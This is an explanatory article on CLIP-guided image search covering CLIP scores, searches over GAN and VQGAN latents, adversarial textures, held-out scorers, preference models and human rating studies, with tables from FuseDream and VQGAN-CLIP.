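# CLIP-guided image search, and how its results fare with other scorers and human raters

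## How an image is searched for and scored

CLIP-guided image search makes a picture from a text description without training a new model. It combines two existing neural networks. An image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well the picture matches the text. A program changes the numbers, scores the new picture with CLIP, and repeats this until the score is very high. The first such programs searched the inputs of GANs, a common type of image generator at the time. Later ones search the random noise that a diffusion model starts from.

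An image with a very high score may show what the text describes. It may instead contain an adversarial texture, a pattern that raises the score without showing people what the text describes, or rely on the written-word shortcut, where the image contains the letters of the prompt but not the thing itself. The CLIP model that steered the search (the guiding scorer) scores all three kinds of image highly. Telling them apart requires human raters, or at least held-out scorers, which are models that had no part in the search. Transfer is the extent to which a gain on the guiding scorer also appears with human raters and held-out scorers.

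### What CLIP measures

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector called its embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, using a method called contrastive training. Each batch contained N = 32,768 pairs, which gave N² possible combinations of an image and a text, only N of them correct. The program computed the cosine similarity of every combination and multiplied it by a learned factor. It used the results to predict which of the N texts came with each image and which of the N images came with each text. It then adjusted the weights to raise the similarity of correct pairs and lower that of incorrect ones.

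The CLIP score of a text T and an image I is that same cosine similarity. With t for the embedding of the text and v for the embedding of the image,

s(T, I) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖).

In theory the score runs from −1 to 1, but in practice it falls in a small part of that range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports no negative values, and values generally from about 0 to 0.4. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports averages between 0.20 and 0.28 for six image generators given real users' prompts. So about 0.3 is already a good score, and even a photograph with a fitting caption is unlikely to score close to 1.

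The cosines stay low partly because training only requires a right pair to score higher than the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues capped the learned factor that multiplies the cosines at 100. At that setting, a right pair at 0.30, in a batch where every wrong pair sits at 0.10, already receives a probability above 99.9%, so raising the 0.30 to 0.90 would gain almost nothing. CLIP's image and text embeddings also lie in separate regions of the space, which holds the cosines down. A search that reaches 0.5 has therefore left the range in which the score has a known meaning, and its score is not evidence of a better match than a photograph with its own caption.

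Papers report CLIP scores on several scales. The CLIPScore metric of Hessel and colleagues is 2.5 × max(cosine, 0), and other papers multiply the cosine by 100, so a cosine of 0.3 may be reported as 0.3, 0.75 or 30.

### Latents and the search

A generator g turns a list of numbers, called the latent z, into a picture g(z). The form of z depends on the generator.

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. In BigGAN, which several early searches used, z has two parts: a vector of Gaussian noise and a vector for the category of object, learned from the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection. Together these few hundred numbers determine the whole picture, and most settings give something close to an ImageNet photograph. A VQGAN has a much larger latent, a grid of vectors that each mainly control one patch of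 the picture. Normally, each vector comes from a learned codebook. The grid can produce far more pictures than BigGAN's latent, including many that do not resemble any photograph.

A diffusion model starts with pure Gaussian noise, which serves as the latent, and removes it in steps (40 in the set-up of Xu and colleagues). In models such as Stable Diffusion, the noise fills a compressed grid, and a decoder turns the cleaned grid into pixels. Unlike BigGAN, these models also receive the prompt at every step, and a setting called classifier-free guidance controls how strongly it affects the image. Even starting noise chosen without a search therefore produces an image somewhat related to the text.

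In every case the search is the same problem, which Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, state for GANs:

find the z that maximises s(T, g(z)).

The search can use gradients or scores alone. CLIP and the generator are both differentiable, so the chain rule gives, for each number in z, the direction in which a small change raises the score. An optimiser such as Adam uses these directions to update z and repeats the process, often several hundred times. A gradient-free search generates a set of candidates, scores them and keeps the best, and it may then draw new candidates near those. The simplest version generates n images and keeps the one with the highest score.

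Searching with gradients usually takes less compute. Liu and colleagues found Adam about 20 times faster than BasinCMA, which they class as gradient-free, because BasinCMA needs many passes through the networks at each step. They also note that gradient methods get stuck more easily at a point where every small change lowers the score. The choice of method also affects how trustworthy the result is, because a gradient carries CLIP's exact sensitivity to every pixel, including changes too faint for people to notice, while a search from scores gets only one number per picture. Adversarial textures are therefore probably harder to reach from scores alone, though still possible.

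### Scorers that did not guide the search

The obvious held-out scorer is another CLIP model. OpenAI trained eight, five with a convolutional image encoder (ResNet) and three with a Vision Transformer, all on the same 400 million pairs. A texture that exploits a quirk of one architecture may fail on another, but all eight models will share any bias that comes from the data. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, includes models trained on other data, the best known being LAION-2B, with two billion pairs. These models are not fully independent of OpenAI's either, because, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out, the makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which pairs to keep. A high score from a second CLIP model is therefore weaker evidence than a high score from an unrelated model.

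R-precision is the share of finished images for which the scorer ranks the true caption above a set of distractor captions. With 99 distractors, chance is 1%. Raising an image's score for every caption equally does not help, since the image has to match its own caption better than the others. The result depends heavily on the distractors. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIP on a similar task with real photographs. Given two captions written by people, one right and one wrong for the image, CLIP scored the right one higher in 99.3% of pairs. When the wrong caption differed from the right one by a single noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the figure was 87.2%. If the same CLIP guides the search and computes R-precision, the test is close to circular, because CLIP is trained to rank the right text first and the search has just pushed the image towards that text.

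An aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive people will find an image. The usual one comes from LAION, the group behind the datasets of that name, and it depends on CLIP. According to Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, its input is the embedding from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 rather than the image itself, and it was trained on people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image. Schuhmann tried networks with nonlinear layers, which had slightly lower error, but kept a linear model because its rankings looked better to the team. A public copy of the code, IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, has five linear layers with the nonlinear steps between them commented out. Five linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the predictor is a weighted sum of the coordinates of v plus a constant.

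For a fixed prompt, the CLIP score is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of v, once v is scaled to length 1. If the same ViT-L/14 guides the search, the CLIP score and the aesthetic score are both linear functions of the same vector, so anything that distorts the vector can distort both. The aesthetic predictor also does not use the prompt, as *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) notes, so its score is not evidence that the image shows what the prompt describes.

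Preference models learn from people's choices between images generated from the same prompt. The model gives the two images scores r₁ and r₂, and training adjusts it so that 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) approaches the probability that people choose the first. Three such models from 2023 recur in the literature. ImageReward learned from 136,892 comparisons and builds on BLIP, a different image-text model from CLIP. PickScore (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023, *Pick-a-Pic*) and HPSv2 (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*) are both versions of OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, a CLIP model, trained further on human choices, so they too may share errors with the CLIP model that guides a search.

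### Asking people

Raters can score one image on a scale or choose between two. A scale can show that every picture in a study is poor, which a choice between two cannot, but different people use the same scale differently. Choosing is easier and gives more consistent answers. Kirstain and colleagues tried several designs for their web application and got the best agreement when they showed two images and allowed a tie.

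The instructions given to annotators matter as much as the form of the task. Wu and colleagues told theirs to prefer an image that clearly looked better and had fewer distortions, even if the other image fit the prompt better. A scorer that measures text match will therefore disagree with some of their choices even when it judges the match correctly.

People also disagree with one another, especially when they compare images from generators of similar quality. In Wu and colleagues' data, annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a weaker generator, but on only 61.6% of comparisons between two systems of similar quality. A test set with many pairs in which one image is clearly better will make every scorer look good.

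### How well the scorers agree with people

The table gives the percentage of image pairs that each scorer ranked as people did. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected these figures in *HPSv3*. HPSv3 is also the name of their preference model, which learned from a collection of choices called HPDv3. The rows for human agreement and chance draw on the earlier papers.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic test (2023) | ImageReward test (2023) | HPD v2 test (2023) | HPDv3 test (2025) |
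|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| One person against another | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 | – |
| Chance | 56.8 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Random guessing scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic because Kirstain and colleagues allow ties and give half a point when either the user or the scorer declares a tie. The human score compares the choices of outside experts with those of the user who wrote the prompt and knew what the picture was meant to be.

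CLIP does badly throughout, and on the newest images it does no better than chance. It still has some use as a measure of how well an image matches its prompt. *DPOK* (2023) breaks the agreement down by type of prompt: CLIP agreed with human labelers in 82% of pairs where the prompt tested colour and 66% where it tested counting, but only 55% on the long prompts of real users. *WeGenBench* (2026) describes CLIPScore as rewarding the presence of the requested objects and colours while missing how they belong together, so a picture with the colours of two subjects swapped still scores high. That fits the DPOK figures reasonably well. CLIP can detect whether the things in the prompt are there, but the HPDv3 pairs mostly test which of two competent pictures people will like.

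The aesthetic predictor's 76.8% on HPD v2 is suspect for the same reason. The predictor has no access to the prompt, yet it beat CLIP by more than 11 points, which suggests that the score depends a good deal on the pairs and the annotators' instructions.

HPD v2 also includes some optimised images. Its test half has 400 pictures from VQGAN+CLIP and 400 from FuseDream, both CLIP-guided searches. Wu and colleagues found that HPSv2 matched human choices 51.5% of the time on pairs with one picture from each, compared with 83.3% overall. People found those pairs hard too. But HPSv2 reached only 70.5% on pairs of VQGAN+CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures, where annotators agreed with each other 81.9% of the time. With FuseDream in place of VQGAN+CLIP, it reached 87.3%. A preference model's average accuracy can evidently hide a weakness on the pictures a CLIP search produces.

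Preference models tend to do best on data collected the same way as their training data. PickScore beats the other 2023 models on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2 does so on HPD v2. The most recent comparison, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), shows the same pattern with HPSv3, whose accuracy is 76.9% on HPDv3 but 60.2% on MM-RewardBench2, a separate benchmark where PickScore gets 58.6% and ImageReward 54.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general multimodal model that is given both images and a question, scores 76.6% on HPDv3 and 75.1% on MM-RewardBench2. It is by far the most consistent of these scorers, but most published searches rely instead on CLIP derivatives for their held-out scores.

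An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how much CLIP's embedding limits a scorer built on it. They trained a preference model on their data twice, once on top of CLIP ViT-H/14 and once on top of Qwen2-VL-7B, a larger model that handles both images and language. The CLIP version reached 63.5% on HPDv3 and the Qwen version about 77%. If an embedding has already lost what people respond to in an image, training the scorer on more human data will not recover it.

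### What selection does to a noisy score

Agreement on ordinary images may not carry over to search results, because a search tends to select images that the scorer overrates. To illustrate, suppose each candidate has a true quality Q and the guiding scorer reports Q + E, where E is its error. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The search makes 100 pictures and keeps the one with the highest score.

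The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average the winning picture is better than a random one by half that amount, 1.77, and error adds the other half.

A held-out scorer might output Q + E′, where E′ also has variance 1 and has a correlation of 0.5 with E. Its average score for the winner would be 2.66, which is the real 1.77 plus half of the guiding scorer's error (0.89). This gain is smaller than the guiding scorer's 3.55, but it still overstates the real improvement by half. The average would be the correct 1.77 if the two scorers' errors were uncorrelated, and 3.55 if they were identical. It therefore matters a great deal that OpenCLIP, the aesthetic predictor and PickScore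 all derive from CLIP in some way, since their errors may be correlated with CLIP's.

The guiding scorer in this example is a rather good one. Under the same assumptions it would rank two random pictures correctly 75% of the time. A scorer that is right 60% of the time, which is roughly CLIP's level on Pick-a-Pic, would bring a quality gain of only about 0.77 from the same 100 pictures. (Human choices are noisy themselves, so the true figure for CLIP may be somewhat higher.)

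Kirstain and colleagues tested this kind of selection with human raters. They generated images from different starting noises and slightly altered prompts, used several scorers to select the best image, and asked people to compare the selections. Raters preferred PickScore's selection to that of CLIP ViT-H/14 in 71.3% of cases, and to the generator's plain output in 71.4%. These nearly equal rates suggest that people liked CLIP's selections hardly more than unselected images. Raters preferred PickScore's selection to the aesthetic predictor's in 85.1% of cases, so selecting by that predictor may have been worse than not selecting at all.

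The calculation is a Gaussian illustration, and it is optimistic in one respect. It implies that more search always improves quality, though by less than it raises the score. With 10,000 candidates, the expected gain in quality rises from 1.77 to about 2.72. This holds as long as every candidate comes from the same population of ordinary pictures, where score and quality are correlated. A gradient search can leave that population and raise the score while quality stays the same or falls. Liu and colleagues sharply raised a photograph's CLIP score by slightly changing its pixels, and the altered photograph looked almost identical to the original.

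## Three ways of searching BigGAN

BigGAN turns most latents into something close to a photograph, so it might keep adversarial textures out of a search. Three programs from 2021 searched BigGAN with CLIP. CLIP-GLaSS used a genetic algorithm and Big Sleep used gradients. FuseDream selected from a large random sample of latents before its gradient search, and replaced the plain CLIP score with a more robust one.

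### Searching with scores and with gradients

*Generating Images from Caption and Vice Versa via CLIP-Guided Generative Latent Space* (Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini, February 2021) describes CLIP-GLaSS, which uses a genetic algorithm because such algorithms explore widely and work with any generator. For BigGAN, each candidate is a string of 1,000 on/off switches, one per ImageNet category, followed by 128 real numbers between −2 and 2 that serve as the noise. Several switches can be on at once, which blends categories.

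The program makes a random population of these strings, turns each into a picture and scores the pictures with CLIP. The higher-scoring strings become parents. Crossover builds a new string by combining entries from two parents, and mutation changes some entries at random. Both operations need a separate version for each part of the string, because a switch can only flip while a real number can move by any amount. The program runs for 500 generations, which takes 5 to 10 minutes on one graphics card.

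CLIP-GLaSS can also search for images that both get a high CLIP score and are classified as real by the discriminator, the second network in a GAN's training. It uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that favours candidates no other candidate beats on both goals, so nobody has to choose how to weight realism against CLIP score. The BigGAN search maximised only the CLIP score because BigGAN's makers had released the generator but not the discriminator.

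Galatolo and colleagues tested the discriminator on StyleGAN2, another GAN, in versions trained on faces, cars and churches. The pictures were cleaner with the discriminator. Without it, they strayed further from each generator's usual subject to match the prompt. Given "a blue car in the snow", the face generator produced a man in a blue sweater in the snow, and the church generator produced a church with a blue blob shaped a little like a car. A person can see what CLIP was responding to in these pictures, so they are partial matches rather than adversarial textures.

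The evidence for CLIP-GLaSS consists of pilot examples. Galatolo and colleagues rated each picture's quality (freedom from artifacts) and relevance (freedom from unexpected elements) as low, medium or high. For BigGAN, they show pictures for three captions, rated high in relevance and medium in quality. They give no held-out scores and used no outside raters, so the examples show that the method can work but not how often it does.

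Big Sleep is slightly older. Ryan Murdock published it as an online notebook in January 2021, the month OpenAI released CLIP, and ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates a command-line version to 18 January. The program starts from a random latent and runs a plain gradient search with Adam. *Generative Search Engines* (Colton, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which Murdock co-wrote, presents the combination of a GAN with CLIP's two encoders as a kind of search engine that generates its results.

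Amy Smith and Simon Colton tried Big Sleep and three other CLIP-guided notebooks for a short paper in *Evo 2021 Late-Breaking Abstracts* (eds. Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar, 2021). Smith, who trained in fine art, made 12 pictures with each notebook from prompts such as "A painting of a holographic dragon". Of the 48 pictures, 39 obviously related to their prompts and three were unusable. Smith and Colton do not break these figures down by notebook, but they describe Big Sleep's pictures as varied and faithful to the prompts. They wrote the prompts themselves and wanted pictures for an art series, which is a more forgiving test than asking strangers what they see.

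They mention that two of the notebooks had no stopping rule, so the user kept the search going for fear of missing a better picture. If a gradient search can raise the score without improving the picture, the extra time may be wasted.

### A dog that scores as a cat

Liu and colleagues published FuseDream in December 2021 to improve on the earlier methods. In their examples, Big Sleep failed to produce a recognisable blue dog, and for a flaming dog it mixed the flames and the animal unnaturally. A plain Adam search of BigGAN's latent space did worse. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the CLIP score itself and support this with two demonstrations.

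The first is the altered photograph from the previous section. They used the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which calculates the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel value and then moves each value by at most a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. To a first approximation the score rises by

ε × (|∂s/∂x₁| + |∂s/∂x₂| + … + |∂s/∂xₙ|),

where x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values. A CLIP model that takes images of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 of them, counting three colours per pixel. If each value moved by ε in a random direction, the rises and falls would mostly cancel. With every direction chosen to help, they add up, and the total can be as much as √n, or about 388, times the typical effect of the random change. A change too faint to see can therefore raise the score a good deal.

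The second demonstration searched BigGAN's latent instead of the pixels. The prompt was "A photo of a cat", and the starting latent produced a dog. The search raised the CLIP score, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours. BigGAN cannot produce arbitrary pixel patterns, but this limit did not prevent the failure, because BigGAN could still produce a picture close to the original dog that CLIP scored much higher as a cat.

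FuseDream's answer is a modified score called AugCLIP:

s_Aug(T, I) = E[s(T, I′)],

where I′ is a randomly altered copy of the image I and E is the average over all such copies. The alterations change the colours, shift the image, resize it or blank out a patch. In practice a program scores a batch of K copies and takes the mean. The alterations are differentiable, so a gradient search can still use the result.

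Averaging the score over shifted copies of a picture helps because an adversarial texture depends on precise alignment. Each small change to a pixel raises the score only if its sign matches that of CLIP's derivative at that pixel. When the picture shifts by a few pixels, many of the changes no longer match, and most of the gain disappears. A visible cat's head, however, raises the score of nearly every copy that still contains it.

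To estimate the size of the effect, suppose the derivatives for the K copies, traced back to the original image, are equally strong but otherwise unrelated. Their average is then √K times weaker than any one of them, so a change of a given size can raise the average score by only 1/√K as much as it could raise a single copy's score. With 32 copies, that is 18%. Real derivatives overlap to some extent, so the actual protection is probably weaker. Averaging also does not block patterns that survive shifts and colour changes, such as large letters.

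Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging barely lowers the scores of images that really match the text, because CLIP learned from pictures with many colours, positions and viewpoints. In their demonstration, a search with AugCLIP quickly turned the same dog into a white cat. The plain CLIP score also rose, by about as much as when the search targeted it directly and the dog remained a dog, so the plain scores alone could hardly show which search had produced a cat. These are single examples, but they are enough to show that the failure exists.

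### Ten thousand starting points

The dog also shows that a gradient search tends to stay near its starting point, and FuseDream's next change is to choose that point carefully. The program draws 10,000 random latents, each with Gaussian noise and the learned vector of a random ImageNet category. It generates a picture from each and keeps the k latents with the highest AugCLIP scores, where k is typically 5 or 10. The search then uses a weighted combination of them,

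z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_k z_k,

with every weight starting at 1/k. For 1,000 steps, Adam adjusts both the weights and the latents z₁ to z_k.

The formula makes it easier for the search to move between latents, but it doesn't extend the range of pictures BigGAN can make, since any latent written this way is still a single latent. Adjusting one weight shifts the whole latent along a direction that already led to a promising picture, so the search can escape a poor local maximum in a few large moves. Averaging k independent noise vectors also shrinks the noise by a factor of √k. BigGAN tends to produce cleaner, less varied pictures from smaller noise, which may account for some of the improvement.

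The first stage selects from 10,000 ordinary BigGAN pictures, in the same way as the Gaussian example in the previous section. It takes about 100 seconds on one graphics card, longer than the 80 seconds of gradient search that follow. The search depends on starting from the learned category vectors. When Liu and colleagues drew the vectors from a Gaussian distribution instead, the pictures were still noise at the end.

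The FuseDream paper also tests BasinCMA on the AugCLIP score, without FuseDream's selection stage. With about five minutes per picture, it failed to make a realistic pineapple or motorbike helmet, though FuseDream managed both. With about 30 minutes, BasinCMA did produce pictures related to the text. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the starting points. It also leaves out CLIP-GLaSS, whose 500-generation search remains untested against either method.

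A composed version of FuseDream handles prompts that name two objects. For "a dog near a boat", ordinary FuseDream drew a boat with a dog-like sail, and for "a butterfly near a boat" it left out the boat. The composed version searches for a foreground and a background picture together and pastes a reduced copy of the first onto the second, trying two sizes and nine positions. A second objective, which measures how similar two images look to people, makes the edges blend. When Liu and colleagues left out this objective for an elephant on a roof, the picture had an obvious seam but about the same AugCLIP score. AugCLIP may resist adversarial textures, but it evidently did not penalize the seam.

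### Two scorers, two winners

Liu and colleagues tested FuseDream and Big Sleep on 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They calculated R-precision with 99 unrelated distractors per picture, once with CLIP and once with an older retrieval model. The older model is a separately trained network that matches pictures with sentences. Neither search used it, so its column measures how well the results transfer to another scorer. The table also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike. The FuseDream rows are for the 256-pixel BigGAN.

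| Source of the pictures | R-precision, CLIP (%) | R-precision, retrieval model (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.84 | 68.58 | 6.09 |
| AttnGAN | 65.66 | 82.98 | 28.76 |
| DM-GAN | 65.45 | 91.87 | 27.34 |
| Big Sleep | 91.89 | 28.75 | 66.46 |
| FuseDream, k = 5 | 96.43 | 65.56 | 21.16 |
| FuseDream, k = 10 | 98.46 | 66.06 | 21.89 |

Big Sleep's pictures score 9 points higher than real photographs for matching their captions when CLIP is the scorer, but 40 points lower when the retrieval model is. The high CLIP result therefore transfers poorly, although the retrieval model's 28.75% is still far above the 1% expected by chance. Some of the shortfall may reflect style rather than content, since a model trained on photographs could give Big Sleep's dreamlike pictures low scores even where a person would recognise the subject.

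FuseDream exceeds real photographs on CLIP by even more, almost 16 points, but comes within 3 points of them on the retrieval model. Both programs use BigGAN, so the generator cannot explain the difference between them. FuseDream's improvement over the other program is about 7 points on CLIP and 37 on the retrieval model. The table doesn't show how much of this improvement comes from AugCLIP and how much from the better starting points, because it has no row with only one of these changes.

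Increasing the search effort from k = 5 to k = 10 brings little or no detectable gain on the held-out measures. It adds 2 points on CLIP and half a point on the retrieval model, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations, and FID gets slightly worse. With the 512-pixel BigGAN, the same change barely affects either R-precision figure and worsens FID from 21.52 to 25.24.

AttnGAN and DM-GAN show the reverse pattern. They are GANs that produce a picture directly from a caption, and their makers trained them on COCO to do well on this retrieval model. DM-GAN beats real photographs by 23 points on the retrieval model but falls 17 points short of them on CLIP. Each method wins on the scorer that shaped its pictures, and also beats real photographs there. A score above the real-photograph level is therefore a warning sign on any scorer.

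FuseDream's 66.06% is better evidence, since its search never used the retrieval model. But the test is easy, because a picture only has to fit its own caption better than 99 captions about other things. A boat with a dog-like sail might well pass. The retrieval model also picks the wrong caption for almost a third of real photographs.

The CLIP column is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not say which CLIP model guided the search or which one computed R-precision. If they used the same model for both, the 98.46% is close to circular. Galatolo and colleagues do not specify their CLIP model either.

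Liu and colleagues report no human study. Their sample pictures are no substitute for one, partly because AugCLIP helped choose them. For example, one set of 36 pictures of a robot on an iced lake contains the highest scorers from 50 runs. People later compared FuseDream's pictures with those of other systems for the 2023 HPD v2 dataset.

### High scores outside the generator's range

Later work on StyleGAN gives reason to doubt that gradients are the main danger and that a genetic search like CLIP-GLaSS would be safer, as the FuseDream results might suggest. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2023) introduced CMA-MAE, a gradient-free algorithm that looks for an archive of good and varied solutions instead of a single best one. In one test, it searched StyleGAN latents for pictures that CLIP matched with "A photo of Beyonce". Two more CLIP scores, for "A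 small child" and "A woman with long blonde hair", determined each picture's cell in a 200 × 200 grid. The algorithm tried to fill as many cells as possible, each with the picture that best matched the main prompt.

All the gradient-free algorithms in this test eventually drifted away from the latents that StyleGAN had learned to handle, and their archives contained poor pictures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis explain that a search can get a high CLIP score by leaving this familiar range, so a high objective value does not guarantee a good picture that fits the prompt. The grid made the problem worse because filling it requires pictures with low scores for the two secondary prompts as well as high ones, and an unrealistic picture is an easy way to get a low score. CMA-MAE stayed in range longer than the others because it spends more time improving the main objective before moving on to new cells.

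In these failures, the generator received inputs unlike those it was trained on and the picture broke down, whereas FuseDream's dog still looked like an ordinary dog. This can happen even when the search doesn't use CLIP's gradients, because random changes can move a latent outside the range the generator was trained on as easily as directed ones.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis first dealt with the drift by restarting the search after 50 iterations. For a second experiment, with Tom Cruise as the subject, they borrowed several methods from people who make art with CLIP. They moved to StyleGAN2, averaged the CLIP score over 32 random cutouts of each picture, and subtracted a penalty when the latent strayed too far from its usual distribution. They credit the VQGAN-CLIP paper for the cutouts, the penalty, and the observation that CLIP does not always give accurate objective values. The cutouts work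 on the same principle as AugCLIP. The penalty's purpose is closer to that of the discriminator in CLIP-GLaSS, but it is computed from the latent rather than the picture.

With the penalty in place, two simpler gradient-free algorithms strayed so far from the region where the generator works properly that their objective values became negative. The searches that used gradients kept theirs positive, in a latent of 9,216 numbers. In this case, gradients helped the search stay in that region with this penalty.

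Fontaine and Nikolaidis used the StyleGAN searches mainly as a benchmark for optimisation algorithms, and they acknowledge that doing well on it can conflict with making good pictures. The benchmark adds up the objective values across the archive, so a poor likeness that CLIP scores highly improves an algorithm's result as much as a good likeness does.

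## VQGAN-CLIP and its human ratings

Fontaine and Nikolaidis borrowed the cutouts and the latent penalty from VQGAN-CLIP (also written VQGAN+CLIP), which uses gradients to search a VQGAN's latent. Katherine Crowson had the idea and released the program in April 2021. Ryan Murdock, who wrote Big Sleep, developed a very similar combination but did not release it. By the time *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) described the method, people had used it over 10 million times through commercial websites. Unlike the papers on CLIP-GLaSS and FuseDream, *VQGAN-CLIP* includes ratings from recruited people.

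### The algorithm

A VQGAN's encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors. The model replaces each vector with the nearest entry in its codebook, and the decoder turns the resulting grid back into a picture. One common version has a codebook of 16,384 entries and uses one vector for each 16 × 16 pixel patch, so a 256 × 256 pixel picture has 256 vectors.

VQGAN-CLIP starts from an image of random pixel values, encodes it, and repeats five steps 400 times:

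1. Replace each vector with its nearest codebook entry and decode the grid into a picture.
2. Cut random crops from the picture and distort them with flips, affine changes (such as shifting, rotating and stretching), changes of perspective, colour changes and added noise.
3. Compare each copy with the prompt, using CLIP, and average the losses.
4. Add a penalty for large numbers in the latent.
5. Update the latent with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.15.

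The first step has no useful derivative, because a small change to a vector usually leaves its nearest entry the same. The standard fix, the straight-through estimator, passes the gradient back as if the replacement had not happened.

The loss in the third step is the squared spherical distance between CLIP's embeddings of the copy and the prompt. Up to a constant factor it is θ², where θ is the angle between the two embeddings:

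θ = arccos s(T, I).

For a single picture, a smaller angle always means a higher CLIP score. The slope of θ² with respect to the score is −2θ/sin θ, which goes from −2.96 at a score of 0.1 to −2.42 at 0.5. Over the usual range, the loss therefore acts much like the plain CLIP score but gives slightly more weight to the copies that match the prompt worst.

With the penalty, the full loss is

L = L_CLIP + α × (Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_N²)/N,

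where Z₁ to Z_N are the numbers in the latent and α sets the strength of the penalty, which the program reduces during the run. The penalty pulls each number towards zero with a force proportional to its size, so a number stays large only if that lowers the CLIP loss by enough to make up for it. Adam makes such a pull more necessary. It scales each number's step by the typical size of its gradient, so a number with a weak but steady gradient moves by about 0.15 per step, just like one with a strong gradient. Without a penalty, parts of the latent that hardly affect the score could drift a long way in 400 steps.

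### What each part suppresses

Crowson and colleagues introduced the distorted copies because the gradient from a single image was very noisy. Averaging over the copies also works against adversarial textures, as it does in AugCLIP. They compared pictures made with no distortions, with one kind and with all of them. Affine changes reduced clutter and duplicated objects, perspective changes made the 3D geometry more consistent, and noise separated the foreground more clearly from the background.

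The crops may cause some of the duplication. CLIP compares every crop with the whole prompt, so a picture with a cathedral in each corner can match the prompt in more crops than a picture with one cathedral in the middle. Crowson and colleagues acknowledge that a crop can cut out an important object, but found that this caused no problems in practice.

Even with the distorted copies, the pictures often contained patches of unwanted texture, which Crowson and colleagues used the latent penalty to correct. On four prompts, they compared the final method with the same search without the penalty, and with an older method called codebook sampling, which adjusts the probability of each codebook entry in each grid cell instead of adjusting the vectors. Both alternatives tended to produce muddled images, while the search with the penalty gave finer detail. Codebook sampling was also slower, and it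 could not use the penalty because it settled on particular codes before the penalty took effect.

These comparisons consist of example pictures without scores. Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a related search in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*. They mostly searched TiTok, a model that describes a whole picture with only 32 codes, starting from ImageNet photographs and using prompts such as "a photo of a tiger". Their held-out scorer was SigLIP, an image-text model trained separately from CLIP. SigLIP scores use a different scale from CLIP scores and can be negative.

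A first experiment showed that SigLIP can expose an adversarial result. Changing a photograph's pixels directly raised the average CLIP score from 0.12 to 0.59 but raised the SigLIP score only from −16.2 to −14.4. Searching the 32 codes raised the CLIP score less, to 0.36, but raised the SigLIP score much more, to −0.3.

Averaging the loss over eight crops improved the match with the text, raising SigLIP from 1.81 to 2.55, but hardly changed the score from CLIP, the guiding scorer (0.39 to 0.40). A latent penalty lowered SigLIP from 2.46 to 2.07 but raised the inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently, from 165 to 182. This suggests that the penalty trades some match with the text for a more coherent picture, which is roughly what Crowson and colleagues wanted from it.

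Lao Beyer and colleagues also searched an ordinary VQGAN grid. Its pictures had a higher CLIP score than those from the 32 codes (0.44 against 0.39), about the same SigLIP score (2.42 against 2.53), and a much worse FID (34.3 against 15.1). The grid's extra freedom therefore raised the score that guided the search without improving the match to the prompt, and it made the pictures less like photographs. The test left out some of VQGAN-CLIP's distortions, so it may understate what the full method can do. Lao Beyer and colleagues say that people mostly use VQGAN-CLIP for art, where these limits are less apparent.

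### Twelve prompts and four systems

Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They compared VQGAN-CLIP with minDALL-E (an independent version of OpenAI's DALL-E) and two forms of GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model. One form used CLIP to steer the removal of noise, and the other used classifier-free guidance. OpenAI had refused access to its full models, so the study used the smaller GLIDE models that OpenAI had released. The table gives the mean rating for each prompt.

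| Prompt | VQGAN-CLIP | GLIDE, CLIP-guided | minDALL-E | GLIDE, classifier-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting of a candy dish | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Coloured pencil drawing of a waterfall | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Fantasy painting of a city by Ivan Aivazovsky | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Beautiful painting of a building in a landscape | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
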